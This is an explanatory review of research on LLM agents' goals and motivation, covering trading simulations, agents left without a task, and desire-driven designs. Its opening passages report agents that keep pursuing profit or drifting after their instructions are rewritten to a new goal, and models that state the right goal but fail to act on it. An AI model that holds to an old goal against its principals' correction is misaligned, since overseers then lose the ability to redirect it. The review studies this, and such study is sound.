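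Several models that had just resisted the emails now copied the drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal after taking over. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and after longer histories that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Many of the others spent new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

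In another test, the same model traded for profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions its goal, without announcing the change in the conversation. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude that reasons first mostly did too.

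So rewriting the sentence that states an agent's goal doesn't always change what the agent pursues, at least if the agent can still read its old history. The tendency to continue a pattern works a little like the bonus that Clarion gives to its current goal, because it helps an agent stick to a task and makes it slow to leave one. Unlike Clarion's bonus, this tendency wasn't written into the models and can't simply be turned down.

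The tendency is non-symbolic, but it is less clear whether it is unreportable. Arike and colleagues asked each model to state its goal at the end of a run. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal, so their reports matched their behaviour fairly well. But a model can read its own past trades, and it may have inferred its goal from them, as an observer would. In the later experiments, some models could state the right goal but did not fully act on it.

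Menon and colleagues ran each version of the trading experiment only ten times, and results varied a lot between runs. They also tried a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. So the habit is real in the trading simulation, but it may be much weaker or stronger in the work agents do for customers.

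### Agents with nothing to do

All the agents discussed so far had a job, but in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and told them in the prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

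Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, then designed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent on bad routes. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and spent its last cycle finding four bugs in the code. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

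The patterns depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. Szeider thinks these tendencies come from training, which seems likely. Three runs per model is few, but this much consistency would be surprising if each run had fallen into a pattern at random.

The models therefore supplied much of the direction. The prompt also supplied some, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The operator's answers influenced the direction too. When one Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent then concluded that finite time gives things meaning.

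The loop determined how long the agents stayed active. Szeider told them in the prompt that they would be called again immediately after each response, and that their final response would become a note to themselves. He set every run to stop at ten cycles, and no agent tried to continue past that point. Because he never ran the agents without the loop or gave them a way to end it, the experiment can't show whether any of them would have continued by choice.

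The researcher could learn more by giving each agent a tool that ends the run, telling it that using the tool is acceptable, and setting no limit on cycles. If GPT-5 kept starting projects for a thousand cycles while another model stopped after three, the difference would come from the models. The loop would still call the model each cycle, but the agent would be able to end the run.

The agents often wrote as though they felt something. The Gemini agent reported "a strong internal pull" to consult its notes before acting. Szeider had all six models rate the histories on a ten-point scale of experience, from none to full human-level awareness. GPT-5, o3 and Grok rated their own histories 1, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 gave theirs an average of 8.3. Different models rated the same history anywhere from 1 to 9, so the ratings are better evidence about the rater than about whether the agents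 felt anything.

### Moving the source of activity inside

Some designers have tried to give language-model agents a reason to act other than a user's request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, built an agent called D2A whose desires have values that fall over time. The language model proposes activities and picks one that should satisfy the agent's current desires. When the value for company is low, for example, the agent might call a friend without being told to.

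Wang and colleagues compared D2A with other language-model agents in simulated runs of up to 42 steps and found that its activities looked more like a person's day than theirs did. This is some evidence that changing needs improve an agent's direction, but the researchers didn't test whether D2A also persisted for longer.

Mikeda and Goertzel, whose own untested design also begins with needs, object that D2A's desires are still prompted in text. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) argues that needs such as hunger are often just reactive and don't capture how people trade one value against another. It proposes an agent that weighs competing values and then uses a symbolic planner to act on them. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes existing human-like agents, including D2A, as running mostly on explicit plans, desires or events. If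 so, even the agents that designers call desire-driven have fairly explicit motivation.

Hu and Ying say even more explicitly that human-like motivation is too complex to build, so their "driver system" simplifies it to automated goal management. A "long-term drive" is a sentence about the agent's role, for example that it is a teacher and should excel at teaching. A "short-term drive" is a task from the user, or part of one. After each step, a separate monitor checks whether the task is finished and whether it needs a subtask. It also checks whether the agent has taken too many steps, and if so, the system halts.

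These aren't drives in the sense used here, because their strength doesn't vary with need. The teacher's sentence is the same after a week of lessons as it was before the first. The monitor is useful because it gives the agent a way to stop, but it is essentially Simon's "impatience" from 1967. Hu and Ying describe how the driver system works but don't compare agents that have it with agents that don't.

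*E2SIM* (2026) comes closer to testing what keeps long activity from becoming repetitive. It simulates people whose goals, plans and knowledge change as they interact in a shared world. In a 60-day simulation, its characters repeated themselves less than those in four simpler systems that relied on prompting, and produced more storylines that the researchers' own evaluator rated as meaningful. Random selection, outside events and new goals all affected the long-term activity. These results come from a single run, and the first two influences don't require anything like a need inside the agent.

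All of these designs still use the outer program. D2A's need for company can change what the agent does next, but that need grows only because the program lowers a number at each step, and it would stop growing if the program stopped.
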